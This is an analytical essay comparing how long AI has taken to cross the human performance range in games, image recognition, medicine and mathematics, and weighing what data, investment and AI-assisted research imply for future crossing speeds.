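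The standards for when AI passed the best humans are also uneven. In chess, AI Impacts chose 2006, when a program called Rybka had a higher rating than any human has ever had. It did not count the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the world champion Garry Kasparov, because one match doesn't prove greater overall strength. Counting it would shorten the crossing from 49 years to 40. The standard for draughts is looser, since the program Chinook never beat the champion Marion Tinsley. In 1994 they drew six games before he withdrew because of illness.

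AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Go player, Ke Jie, in May 2017, and a new version in October won 89 of 100 games against the May version. Grace calculated that if the May version would have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version should win more than half of its games against him. In StarCraft, the benchmark for top human performance is only an AI's 2018 victory over one strong professional, who seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship circuit. In ImageNet, it is the 5.1% error rate of the better of two trained annotators, which a program beat in 2015.

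Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares ophthalmologists with programs that detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by high blood sugar. There is no beginner benchmark for this task. The first program, in 1996, was already just below the ophthalmologists' level, and a Google program matched them in late 2016.

| Skill | Years below the range | Years inside the range | Years above it, up to 2020 | Share of time to superhuman level spent inside |
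|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | about 0 | 49 (1957–2006) | 14 | about 100% |
| StarCraft | about 0 | 20 (1998–2018) | 2 | about 100% |
| English draughts | about 4 | 38 (1956–1994) | 13, until perfect play in 2007 | about 90% |
| Go | under 19 | over 30 (before 1987–2017) | 3 | over 60% |
| ImageNet | over 14 | 3 (2012–2015) | 5 | at most 18% |
| Diabetic retinopathy | unknown | at least 20 (1996–2016) | not recorded | unknown |

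The last column shows the years AI spent inside the human range as a share of the total years it spent below and inside it. For draughts that is 38 out of 42, and for ImageNet at most 3 out of 17. The draughts figures could be off by several years. If AI reached beginner level only in 1961, the draughts share falls to about 77%. AI Impacts gives 21 years for StarCraft and about ten for retinopathy, but its own dates imply 20 for each.

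If the human range were narrow in every skill and progress were uniform, all these shares would be small. Only ImageNet's is.

### Did progress change speed?

A large share could mean either that AI slowed down at human level or that the human range is wide. Telling these apart requires a scale of ability as well as dates, and chess has Elo ratings. The best programs rose from 800 Elo in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, or about 43 points a year. By July 2020 the best program was at 3558, a gain of about 47 points a year since 2006. Progress was therefore slightly faster above the human range than inside it. The crossing took 49 years because 2,100 Elo points separate beginners from champions, so the chess record supports the uniform-speed premise and counts against a narrow range.

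The rate of improvement may have changed during those 49 years. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* uses a Swedish rating list on which the best program had 1631 points in 1984. That would mean the best programs gained about 31 points a year before 1984 and 58 a year from then until 2006. But the list covers ordinary commercial machines, and purpose-built ones were stronger in the 1980s, so 31 is probably too low and 58 too high.

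For ImageNet, the answer depends on the scale used to measure performance. A program that guessed among the 1,000 categories would be right 0.5% of the time. The untrained human level is 80.5 percentage points higher, and the trained level is another 13.9 points above that. If AI improved by a constant number of points per year, it would spend about 15% of the time between guessing and the trained level inside the human range, close to the observed maximum of 18%. This assumes that AI could only guess in 1998, when the pioneering image classifier LeNet appeared. Nobody can check that assumption on ImageNet, which dates from 2009.

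The annual ImageNet contest gives firmer figures. The winning program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012, then to about 3.6% in 2015. Progress slowed from about 6.5 percentage points a year in the first period to 3.9 in the second. But the share of remaining errors eliminated each year rose from about 26% to about 38%, so progress sped up on a logarithmic scale.

Retinopathy programs fit the premise worst. Johnson reports each program's sensitivity, the percentage of diseased cases it catches, and its specificity, the percentage of healthy cases it clears. Adding the two gives a crude score out of 200.

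| Program or comparison | Sensitivity | Specificity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 82 | 95 | 177 |
| First program, 1996 | 88.4 | 83.5 | 171.9 |
| 2007 | 86 | 77 | 163 |
| 2013 | 97 | 59 | 156 |
| Another team, 2016 | 94 | 72 | 166 |
| Google, late 2016 | 97.5 | 93.4 | 190.9 |

On these figures, AI got no closer to matching the doctors for twenty years and then overtook them in one step. But the teams tested their programs on different images, so later programs may have faced harder cases. An article in Retinal Physician describes a fairer comparison of seven algorithms on the same 311,604 images from American veterans. Their sensitivity ranged from about 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders. AI can evidently cross the human range on one set of images and still be within or below it on another.

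### Who marks the bottom

A chess beginner may be a brilliant physicist who has just learned the rules, whereas the village idiot is less able than other people at most things. AI Impacts notes that human performance at most tasks goes down to nothing, since someone in a coma can't do them at all. If that person marked the bottom of the human range, AI would never be below the range in any skill.

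Raising the bottom of the human range also shortens the crossing considerably. AI Impacts cites 1500 Elo as an average player's rating and 2200 as professional level. If chess programs' ratings rose at a constant rate from 1957 to 2006, they passed the average player in about 1973 and the weakest professionals in about 1990. The crossing then takes 49 years from a beginner's level, 33 from an average player's and 16 from a professional's. The 16-year figure would matter most to an employer deciding whether to replace a professional, but a figure closer to 49 years is more relevant to Yudkowsky's argument.

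The poker record in *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project prompted by AI Impacts, has the same problem. It lists over 14 years between the first serious poker program and one that played better than average in 1997, then another 18 years until a program became unbeatable at limit hold 'em in its simplest, two-player form in 2015. But the first program, ORAC, was apparently better than a first-time player by 1983. If the human range starts with a first-time player, AI spent no recorded time below it and 32 years inside it. The top mark is also doubtful, because a program can be better than the best human without being unbeatable. The University of Alberta's Polaris, developed in 2007, had already beaten a team of six professionals. If that victory marks the top, AI went from above average to superhuman in about ten years.

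The small share of time that AI spent in the human range on ImageNet also depends on these choices. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* starts the clock with the first contest in 2010, sets a beginner's error rate at about twice the trained annotator's, and counts a program as superhuman once its error rate is half the annotator's. By these definitions, AI took three years to reach the human range and four to cross it, so it spent 57% of the time inside. The project calls the annotator's 5.1% error rate "average human performance", while AI Impacts uses the same figure as the top of the human range.

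AI Impacts' earlier starting date seems better, since people were working on image classification well before 2010. The contrast with chess also remains when both are counted from 1950. AI was in the human range for 88% of the time it took to become superhuman at chess, but for less than 5% of the time it took to become superhuman at image classification.

The StarCraft estimate has a different fault, because it takes its beginner's mark from the original game of 1998 but its professional mark from StarCraft II, a sequel from 2010. If programs could beat beginners at the sequel from its release, the crossing took eight years. Some observers also denied that AlphaStar, the winning program, had outplayed its opponents, because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, thought this complaint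 mostly correct. If so, AlphaStar may have reached the top human level in speed of control before it did in strategy.

### Training and the width of the range

Differences in how much people practise probably explain much of the spread in the table. World chess champions are the best of many millions of players and have usually trained since childhood, whereas the ImageNet annotators practised on a few hundred images. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody knows how well a highly talented and fully trained person could do on ImageNet, because it isn't a popular activity.

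If chess were as obscure as ImageNet, the best human might be someone who had played for a few weeks and reached 1100 Elo. AI, gaining 43 points a year, would then have crossed the human range from 800 to 1100 in seven years. The crossing would have been faster, with no improvement in chess programs, because the human range would have been much narrower. Similarly, AI might have needed more than three years to cross the human range at ImageNet if people competed at it as seriously as they do at chess.

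*AI Performance on Human Tasks* reports that most human errors on ImageNet came from confusing similar categories, such as breeds of dog, or from not knowing that a category existed. People can fix both with study. Much of the gap between untrained people's 81% and trained people's 95% therefore comes from familiarity with the list of labels, and is weak evidence of any difference in their eyes or brains.

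Training also affects where the bottom of the human range lies. A newcomer to chess knows only the rules, so even a crude program can compete with them. An adult with no training on ImageNet has still spent a lifetime looking at objects, and AI needed more than 14 years to catch up with such adults. This may be the main reason why AI entered the human range almost immediately in chess but so late in vision.

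Board games are a poor sample, and AI Impacts warns that slow crossings may be less common elsewhere. It suggests that general intelligence might be different because training affects it less. If practice widens the human range in games, the range in general ability could be narrower, and AI could cross it in less time.

The evidence outside board games is thin. In the quiz show Jeopardy!, AI took two or three years to get from the lower end of champion level to beating the world champion in 2011. AI Impacts guessed that the full range from beginner to champion was at least four times as wide, so crossing it would take a decade or more. It also cites an estimate that twenty years of work on robotic grasping had covered less than 1% of the distance to human level. At that rate, robots would need about 2,000 more years to get there. That forecast is doubtful, because slow progress far below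 the human range can be a bad guide to speed near it.

AI Impacts adds that these records are less informative if future AI improves in a very different way, such as by redesigning itself. The historical crossing times would then be too long as estimates for future AI, but the human range would still be just as wide relative to the range below it.

### Sudden scores at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for secondary-school students, provides a clear human standard for more recent AI. Contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each. In July 2024, two Google DeepMind programs together scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into a formal language, and the programs took up to three days on some. In July 2025, a Google DeepMind model and an OpenAI model each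 scored 35, the minimum for gold that year. Both worked in ordinary language and within the contestants' time limit. Neither solved the sixth problem, though several students got full marks.

AI moved from silver in 2024 to gold in 2025 by gaining seven points, but one more point would have earned gold in 2024, so the change in medal makes the improvement look larger. The medals and scores also leave out part of the improvement, because the 2025 models worked without the translation and the extra days.

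Olympiad scores can't be used to time the whole crossing, because most adults would score zero. An AI that scores zero could be worse than everyone or better than 99% of people. It could improve for years and pass most people while still scoring zero, then reach gold within a few months. A seemingly sudden crossing of the human range may therefore cover only the last small part of it.

A percentage score can jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily. Suppose a test's problems are all about equally difficult, and an AI's score follows the S-shaped formula behind Epoch AI's index, with a slope of 2. If the AI's skill rises by one unit every year and matches the problems' difficulty in the third year, its yearly scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Of the 96-point rise, 76 points come between the second and fourth years.

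Long tasks have a similar effect. If a proof has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes only 0.5% of its proofs. If the error rate per step then halves every year, the AI finishes 8% after one year, 28% after two, 53% after three and 73% after four. Someone who saw only the first and fourth scores might conclude that AI had suddenly learned to prove theorems.

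This doesn't change when AI passes particular people on the same test. If a weak student scores 12% and a strong one 88%, the AI in the first example takes two years to go from the weak student's level to the strong one's, because they are only two units of skill apart. It is a mistake to treat a jump in the score as a burst of progress and then expect a similar burst on a test where people are further apart.

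### Uneven skills

These crossings are all in separate skills, while Yudkowsky's diagram is about intelligence in general. AI is better at some skills than others, so the dates when it enters and leaves the human range of general intelligence can vary widely depending on how one combines the skills.

Let *e*ᵢ be the year when AI enters the human range in skill *i*, and *x*ᵢ the year when it reaches the top. Two natural definitions are

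broad crossing = latest *x*ᵢ − earliest *e*ᵢ

strict crossing = latest *x*ᵢ − latest *e*ᵢ.

The broad crossing starts when AI reaches the bottom of the human range in any skill, and the strict crossing starts when it has reached the bottom in every skill. Both end when AI has reached the top in every skill. Among the six skills in the first table, AI entered the range first in draughts, in 1956, and last in ImageNet, in 2012. The last skill in which it reached the top was StarCraft, in 2018. The broad crossing therefore took 62 years, longer than the crossing for any single skill, and the strict crossing took six years.

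Both figures combine results from different machines, since AlphaGo can't diagnose eye disease and Chinook can't play StarCraft. They show how much uneven progress across skills can lengthen the period during which AI is human-level at something. If AI took equally long to cross the human range in every skill but entered the range in only one new skill each decade, each additional skill would add ten years to the broad crossing.

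The strict definition seems closer to Yudkowsky's picture. The village idiot can hold a conversation, recognise his mother and find his way home, so an AI that fails badly at any such ordinary task arguably hasn't reached his level. Under this definition, a quick crossing is more likely, because it can never take longer than AI takes to cross the human range in the skill it masters last. But an AI that meets this standard may by then be far better than any human at most other things. People might therefore have very little time to study an AI whose abilities were human-level overall, even after decades of studying machines with some human-level skills.

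### Yudkowsky's concession

In 2025, a user on X wrote that the "tiny gap" on the diagram had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". In his defense, he added that the crossing was less than 7% of the distance in AI's 75-year journey, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024.

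Seven per cent of 75 years is five years and three months. Yudkowsky didn't say which five years he meant, and if AI reached the village idiot's level in 2024, it had been inside the human range for only about a year when he made the claim. He also called the 7% a share of the distance, but he calculated it from years, so it isn't separate evidence of how far apart the village idiot and Einstein are in intelligence.

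As an estimate of the crossing time, though, it is much weaker than the claim in his 2006 chapter, since five years is about sixty times as long as a month. Five years is also roughly how long AI would take at a steady rate of progress if the human range were a thirteenth as wide as everything below it. He has given up the extremely short crossing but kept a fairly narrow range. The defence is reasonable but limited, because five years is short in a history of 75 but long enough for governments to notice what is happening.

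Yudkowsky added that he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had made against him on the matter. He seems to have meant his disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about whether AI would win Olympiad gold by the end of 2025. Christiano had put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky above 16%. The result favours Yudkowsky only modestly, since his stated figure also implied that gold was unlikely. The disagreement was about when AI would reach a high level in mathematics, not how long it would take to cross the human range, so AI could have won gold in 2025 after either a month or thirty years within that range.

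His reply started an argument about whether anything had been refuted. One commenter was puzzled by the concession because they had read the diagram as a claim about how much room there is above Einstein, which recent AI doesn't test. The person who had called the diagram wrong agreed and apologised for being careless. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, then told them there was nothing to take back. He had conceded an error about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and neither of them had been discussing the room above Einstein.

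Others thought it was too early to call even that an error. One commenter argued that the best available language models barely reasoned until December 2024, and that two systems had Olympiad gold eight months later. In this commenter's view, the diagram would look good if AI matched Einstein within another couple of years. Another said that even ten more years, with a slump in AI research on the way, would be close to a vertical line. That is true on a long enough time axis, but Yudkowsky had forecast something much faster. In his debate with Robin Hanson, he used "fast" to mean that an AI would rise far above everything around it in weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. A commenter who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as the Singularity Institute is now called, remembered him as predicting days, weeks or months, and thought that many of the group's other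 predictions depended on that speed.

A more serious defence is that current language models are not the kind of mind the diagram was about. On this view, they reached a seemingly human level by imitating human writing, and their progress has been slower since then because of that method. A mind whose algorithms worked as well as a person's might still go from village idiot to Einstein very quickly. One commenter who held this view still expected "pretty much that chart" once such a mind existed. Another challenged people to explain why good test results showed that a model had even a village idiot's intelligence.

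One commenter suggested that language models may have mediocre intelligence but make up for it with an enormous amount of knowledge, including knowledge of how to solve problems. They would then cross the human range of performance slowly, because adding knowledge improves performance less than adding intelligence does. This could be true even if small differences between brains separate idiots from geniuses. As evidence, the commenter pointed out that models need far more examples than people to learn something. A critic replied that developers of game-playing AI had hardly tried to reduce the number of examples, since a program can easily generate games by playing against itself. Such programs are also far smaller than human brains, and larger networks tend to learn more from the same data.

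The defence has some basis in what Yudkowsky wrote, since he expected a fast crossing mainly from AI that could improve itself. But if passing human exams and winning Olympiad medals doesn't place a machine inside the human range, then the crossing hasn't started, and Yudkowsky's figure of 7% can't be a measurement of it. People who take this view could make it testable by naming the abilities that would put a machine at the village idiot's level, before any machine has them. Otherwise they could explain away a slow crossing by any future AI by saying that it, too, was the wrong kind of mind.

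## What could make progress slow down or speed up at human level

Past crossings show how fast AI moved through the human range in chess or image classification, but they don't settle whether progress will slow down or speed up at human level. It could slow down because AI learns from human work and human judgement, which both become scarce near the top of the human range. It could speed up because useful AI attracts money and can do some of the research that improves it, and because better methods may get more out of added hardware.

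The supply of text and investment in chips directly affect how fast AI progresses, unlike the similarity of human brains. If anatomists found that Einstein's brain had a quite different structure from the village idiot's, the internet would still hold the same amount of text, and investors would have the same reasons to buy chips.

### Running out of human examples

AI trained to predict human writing might rise quickly to an ordinary human level and then slow down, even if a brilliant mind were barely harder to build than a dull one. A language model starts with random parameters and produces gibberish, but after a few months of computing it can write much as people do. Developers can collect an enormous amount of ordinary writing from the internet for it to learn from, but far less by people of Einstein's ability.

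A shortage of examples from more able people would hardly slow AI between the village idiot and the average person, but it would get steadily worse from there to Einstein. As a rough calculation, suppose that ability follows a bell curve and everyone writes the same amount. About one page in 6 then comes from someone more than one standard deviation above average, one in 44 from someone more than two above, one in 740 from more than three, and one in 32,000 from more than four. Examples therefore become 7 times rarer when the threshold rises from one standard deviation to two, 17 times rarer from two to three, and 43 times rarer from three to four.

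Learning from human writing limits a model less than these figures suggest. Experts write a disproportionate share of textbooks, and a model can outdo the people it imitates if they make different mistakes. If 101 students each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. A model that learned to give the most common answer would be more accurate than any of the students, but it would still fail on questions that most people get wrong.

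Researchers disagree about how much data matters. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument that most apparent progress in algorithms is progress in data. Filtering the training text seems to give only a one-time gain, but developers can buy or generate more data for the later stages of training. The paper also cites research suggesting that better algorithms mostly let a model learn more from the same data, in which case data may never become a bottleneck.

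The main reply to the imitation theory is that measured progress shows no clear break. METR's time horizons rose smoothly up to about GPT-4, while developers were gaining most from larger models and more text, and they have kept rising since other methods took over. If anything, they have risen faster recently. Epoch AI's index also started rising faster in 2024.

Defenders of the theory say the curve that matters is progress within a training run. A single run takes a model from nothing to a roughly human level in months, whereas every advance beyond that has required people to do new research. Both sides may be right, because the defenders are describing the months within a run and their critics the years between models. How quickly AI crosses the human range depends on when successive models pass people, so progress between models is the relevant measure unless a future run goes from below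 the village idiot to above Einstein.

Progress from imitation alone may still have slowed, since models that don't reason at length have improved less than half as fast on Epoch AI's index as models that do. But developers may also have put less effort into models that don't reason at length.

### Judging work better than one's own

Developers also train models on human judgements. They show people two answers, ask which is better, and adjust the model towards the preferred one. This can teach a model to write better than its judges, since many people who couldn't write a good novel can recognise one. This method becomes less useful once the judges can't tell which answer is better.

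If a judge picks the better answer 90% of the time, a majority of three such judges is right about 97% of the time. If the answers are so advanced that each judge is right only 55% of the time, developers need about 270 judges for the majority to be right 95% of the time, and at 50% no number is enough. If the judges share a bias towards confident nonsense and are right less than half the time, adding more of them makes the majority verdict worse.

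This slowdown would start somewhat above the judges' own level. It might start near the middle of the human range if the judges are casual workers, and near the top or beyond it if they are leading scientists.

Judging AI's work can also slow progress by taking up people's time. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June 2026, because Claude was writing so much code. If review takes up a fifth of a project's time, the project can go at most five times as fast, even if AI does everything else instantly. Reviewers who trust AI more could check less, but they would miss more of its mistakes.

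### Tasks that a computer can check

Developers can avoid both limits when a computer can check the result. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. A program can test whether code runs or whether a formal proof is valid, so people don't need to write example answers or judge the attempts.

The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts on average, it has only about a 10% chance of solving it in 1,000 attempts. Developers therefore need tasks that the model can solve sometimes but not reliably, and they have to keep replacing them as the model improves. Cunningham and colleagues think people are only beginning to learn how to build good training environments, though AI may help design later ones.

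Self-play solves this problem in games. A chess player rated 1300 would beat one rated 2800 about once in 5,600 games, and would learn little from nearly always losing. A program playing an equally strong copy of itself wins half of the decisive games, and the copy improves whenever the program does. AlphaGo Zero, which appeared in October 2017, learned Go this way, without any human games, and became stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the world's best player. The rules of Go determine who wins, so it could learn from its games even though no human could have judged its moves.

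Most work has no fixed rules that let a program score the result. A company can't replay a merger a million times to see which terms were best, and no program can test a new theory in history. Cunningham and colleagues expect any rapid acceleration to come first in fields where results are easy to check, such as software, games and mathematics, and later in other fields. AI might then leave the human range in mathematics long before it reaches the top of that range in management. The gap could still close if an AI that is good only at checkable tasks found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

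### Money for useful systems

An AI that can do paid work earns money, which its developer can spend on chips, data and researchers. This could speed up progress starting at the bottom of the human range, where AI first becomes worth using for some jobs. The speedup could start earlier, since investors can fund developers before their AI earns money. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, but that their budgets still come largely from outside investment.

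Investment made before AI reaches human level reduces how much the speed of progress changes at that point. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* reports that the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Much of recent AI progress already depends on that growth. If the stock keeps growing at the same rate as AI crosses the human range, investment will sustain roughly the present speed of progress. Investment would accelerate progress only if it made the stock grow faster.

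Growth in the computing power used to train AI may instead slow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year, and could grow another 10,000-fold before it meets limits such as the supply of electricity. At that rate, it would reach those limits in about six years. Opposition from residents could make this happen sooner. Cunningham and colleagues report that it led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such limits depend on the date and on how much developers have already spent, so they would slow AI inside the human range only if AI happened to be in that range when developers reached them.

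### AI that improves AI

AI could also speed up its own development by doing some of the research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that if AI matched human researchers, the number of AI systems doing research could grow 25-fold a year, because computing power for running models grows about 2.5-fold a year and the efficiency of running them improves about tenfold. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year.

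Suppose that human researchers supply one unit of effort a year, and that AI's effort grows 25-fold a year and matches theirs in 2030. The total is then 1.04 units in 2029, 2 in 2030 and 26 in 2031. Total effort less than doubles in the year before AI matches people, then grows thirteenfold in the year after. AI progress wouldn't necessarily speed up that much, because the easiest discoveries come first and many experiments need scarce computing power.

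This speed-up would come fairly late in the crossing, because most people couldn't do the research. In the earlier example, AI at its old speed would take 3.7 years to cross the human range. If it started to help with research only halfway up, the first half would still take more than 1.8 years, even if AI then finished the crossing instantly. AI could help sooner if some parts of research needed only narrow skills.

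### The comparison with a nuclear pile

Yudkowsky used the first nuclear reactor to explain why such feedback might suddenly take off. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. Let *k* be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If *k* is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and one neutron leads to a total of

1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1 / (1 − *k*).

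The total is 2 if *k* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1, the total has no limit. A small change in *k* therefore affects the total far more when *k* is close to 1 than when it is low.

In December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of their pile of uranium and graphite a few inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then steadied, until pulling the rod out another foot brought *k* to 1.0006. The level then doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. Growth was this slow only because uranium releases a few of its neutrons late. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

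For AI, *k* would be the further improvement that each improvement makes possible. Yudkowsky describes three scenarios. In the first, *k* stays below 1 because equal gains require exponentially more computing power. In the second, *k* is slightly above 1, and the economy speeds up gradually as AIs take over more of its mental work. In the third, *k* is well above 1, and an AI improves extremely fast by rewriting its own software or acquiring more hardware.

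His case for the third draws partly on human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence apparently didn't become exponentially harder to improve. He calls this argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also leaves out feedback, because natural selection didn't get better at designing brains as brains improved. He replies that an AI, unlike early humans, could use its gains to improve its own mind, so its intelligence should grow faster than theirs did.

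The reactor example shows that a smooth increase in ability could cause an abrupt change in the speed of progress, though Yudkowsky says he doesn't mean it as an argument by analogy. It doesn't show at what level of ability the change would happen. That would depend on when AI became good enough at AI research, which could happen below the level of the average person, far above Einstein's, or not at all.

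### Whether feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of this feedback. They ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human researchers, chips or other outside inputs. In their model, this requires

return to research × research gain from better AI × AI gain from better algorithms > 1.

The first factor is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually results from 1% more research effort. They put it at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. The third factor is about 6.5, since a model gains about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index when its training compute rises by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect. The second factor must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index would have to make research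 about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, which scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by about 15%.

The second factor is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, made them four times as productive. Early in 2025, when the best Claude model scored about 16 points lower than Opus 4.8, it wasn't clear that AI helped engineers at all. If productivity rose fourfold over those 16 points, each point added about 9%, compounded. At 15% a point, productivity would have risen ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

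At 9% a point, the product of the three factors is about 0.56. Each 1% improvement in algorithms therefore eventually leads to another 0.56%, then another 0.31%, and so on, for a total of 2.3%. Feedback can thus more than double the original improvement while still being too weak to sustain itself, so progress would slow down again if people stopped adding chips and researchers.

The 9% figure may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their fourfold gain. It may also be too low. If the whole gain came from the last eight points, each of those added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Two of the same researchers call the calculation "very loose" in a METR note (2026) and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

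Bottlenecks could also end an acceleration soon after it started. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total falls from $100 million to $50.5 million, so the developer can train only about twice as many models for the same money. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples, and note that many observers think AI is still picking only the low-hanging fruit. If they are right, progress would speed up for a while and slow down once the easy improvements were gone.

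### What AI companies reported in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its own research and development Claude does. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, but is not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured.

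The Chinese site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work. According to the article, Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and had Claude models rate how automated each kind of task was. Those ratings could be biased, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The speedup would be larger if Claude also saved time on the tasks where it collaborates.

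OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. Part of the increase may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la…* (2026) points out.

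Infobae also reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with OpenAI's coding assistant. One said his own idea worked well only after the assistant suggested a change. Others complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close checking.

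AI did less well in independent tests of original research. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper the agents had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the improvement in the paper, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The test covered only one invention, so agents might do better or worse on others.

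METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model. People had already made this training 33 times faster, and The Decoder reports that the AI models made only small contributions. But METR estimates that each 1% gain takes people about $2,500 of work, so people would have gained only about 4% with $10,000.

The strongest evidence of faster progress comes from METR's eleven-week investigation of Anthropic, published in November. METR's main estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times as fast (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). AI may account for 80% of the acceleration, though METR considers this figure uncertain (stol.it, *KI macht sich selber besser*). METR is confident that faster growth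 in training compute isn't the cause, but also found that AI can't yet independently make major contributions to the most important stages of training.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic had not found such a doubling by early November, but it told prospective investors then that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's evidence shows that Anthropic has already met it. METR's range also includes speeds well below double, and about a year of data from one company is a weak basis for extrapolation. But these findings make it harder to assume that AI will cross the rest of the human range at the 2024 pace.

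A doubled pace is consistent with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, because feedback of 0.56 would multiply other improvements by 2.3. To find out whether the feedback has become self-sustaining, researchers would need to test whether progress keeps accelerating when outside inputs stop growing, which no company has tried.

### Brains, chess programs and added hardware

General methods might also gain more from extra hardware than chess programs did. Grace's estimate of 300 Elo points per doubling of brain size multiplies the seven standard deviations in a doubling by the correlation of one third with intelligence. It then assumes that half of the gain carries over to chess, where a standard deviation is about 300 points:

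7 × 1/3 ≈ 2, and 2 × 1/2 × 300 = 300 points.

The correlation may overstate the effect of brain size on intelligence. Good childhood nutrition, for example, could increase both. If only half of the correlation comes from size itself, the gain falls to about 175 points.

The link to chess is weaker still. Grace cites a book that also gives 300 points, but she calls the book's estimate unjustified. She justifies the factor of one half by supposing that intelligence explains half of the variation in chess performance. That would normally imply a correlation of about 0.7, which would make the gain about 420 points. If intelligence explains only a tenth of the variation, the gain would be about 190 points.

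Even 175 points is about three to six times what chess programs gained from a doubling of hardware, so Grace's comparison holds even with a fairly large error. But a larger brain differs from a faster computer because it has more cells and connections, while a chess program with twice the hardware mostly searches more positions. Grace concludes only that, if hardware matters enough compared with software, AI based on an understanding of human intelligence might cross the human range faster than chess programs did.

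Language models provide more direct evidence about a general method. They gain about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's index each time computing power grows by a factor of 2.7, or about 4.5 points per doubling. Cunningham and colleagues note that this relationship has been nearly constant over many orders of magnitude. Hardware has therefore given them steady gains on the index, with no sign of a jump when they reached human level on some tasks.

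Grace's estimate uses measurements of human brains, but it doesn't require humans to be close together in mind-design space or in chess skill. If chess players differed twice as much, their range would be 3,000 Elo points instead of 1,500, and the standard deviation would be 600. The same calculation would then give 600 points per doubling, so crossing the range would still take five doublings.
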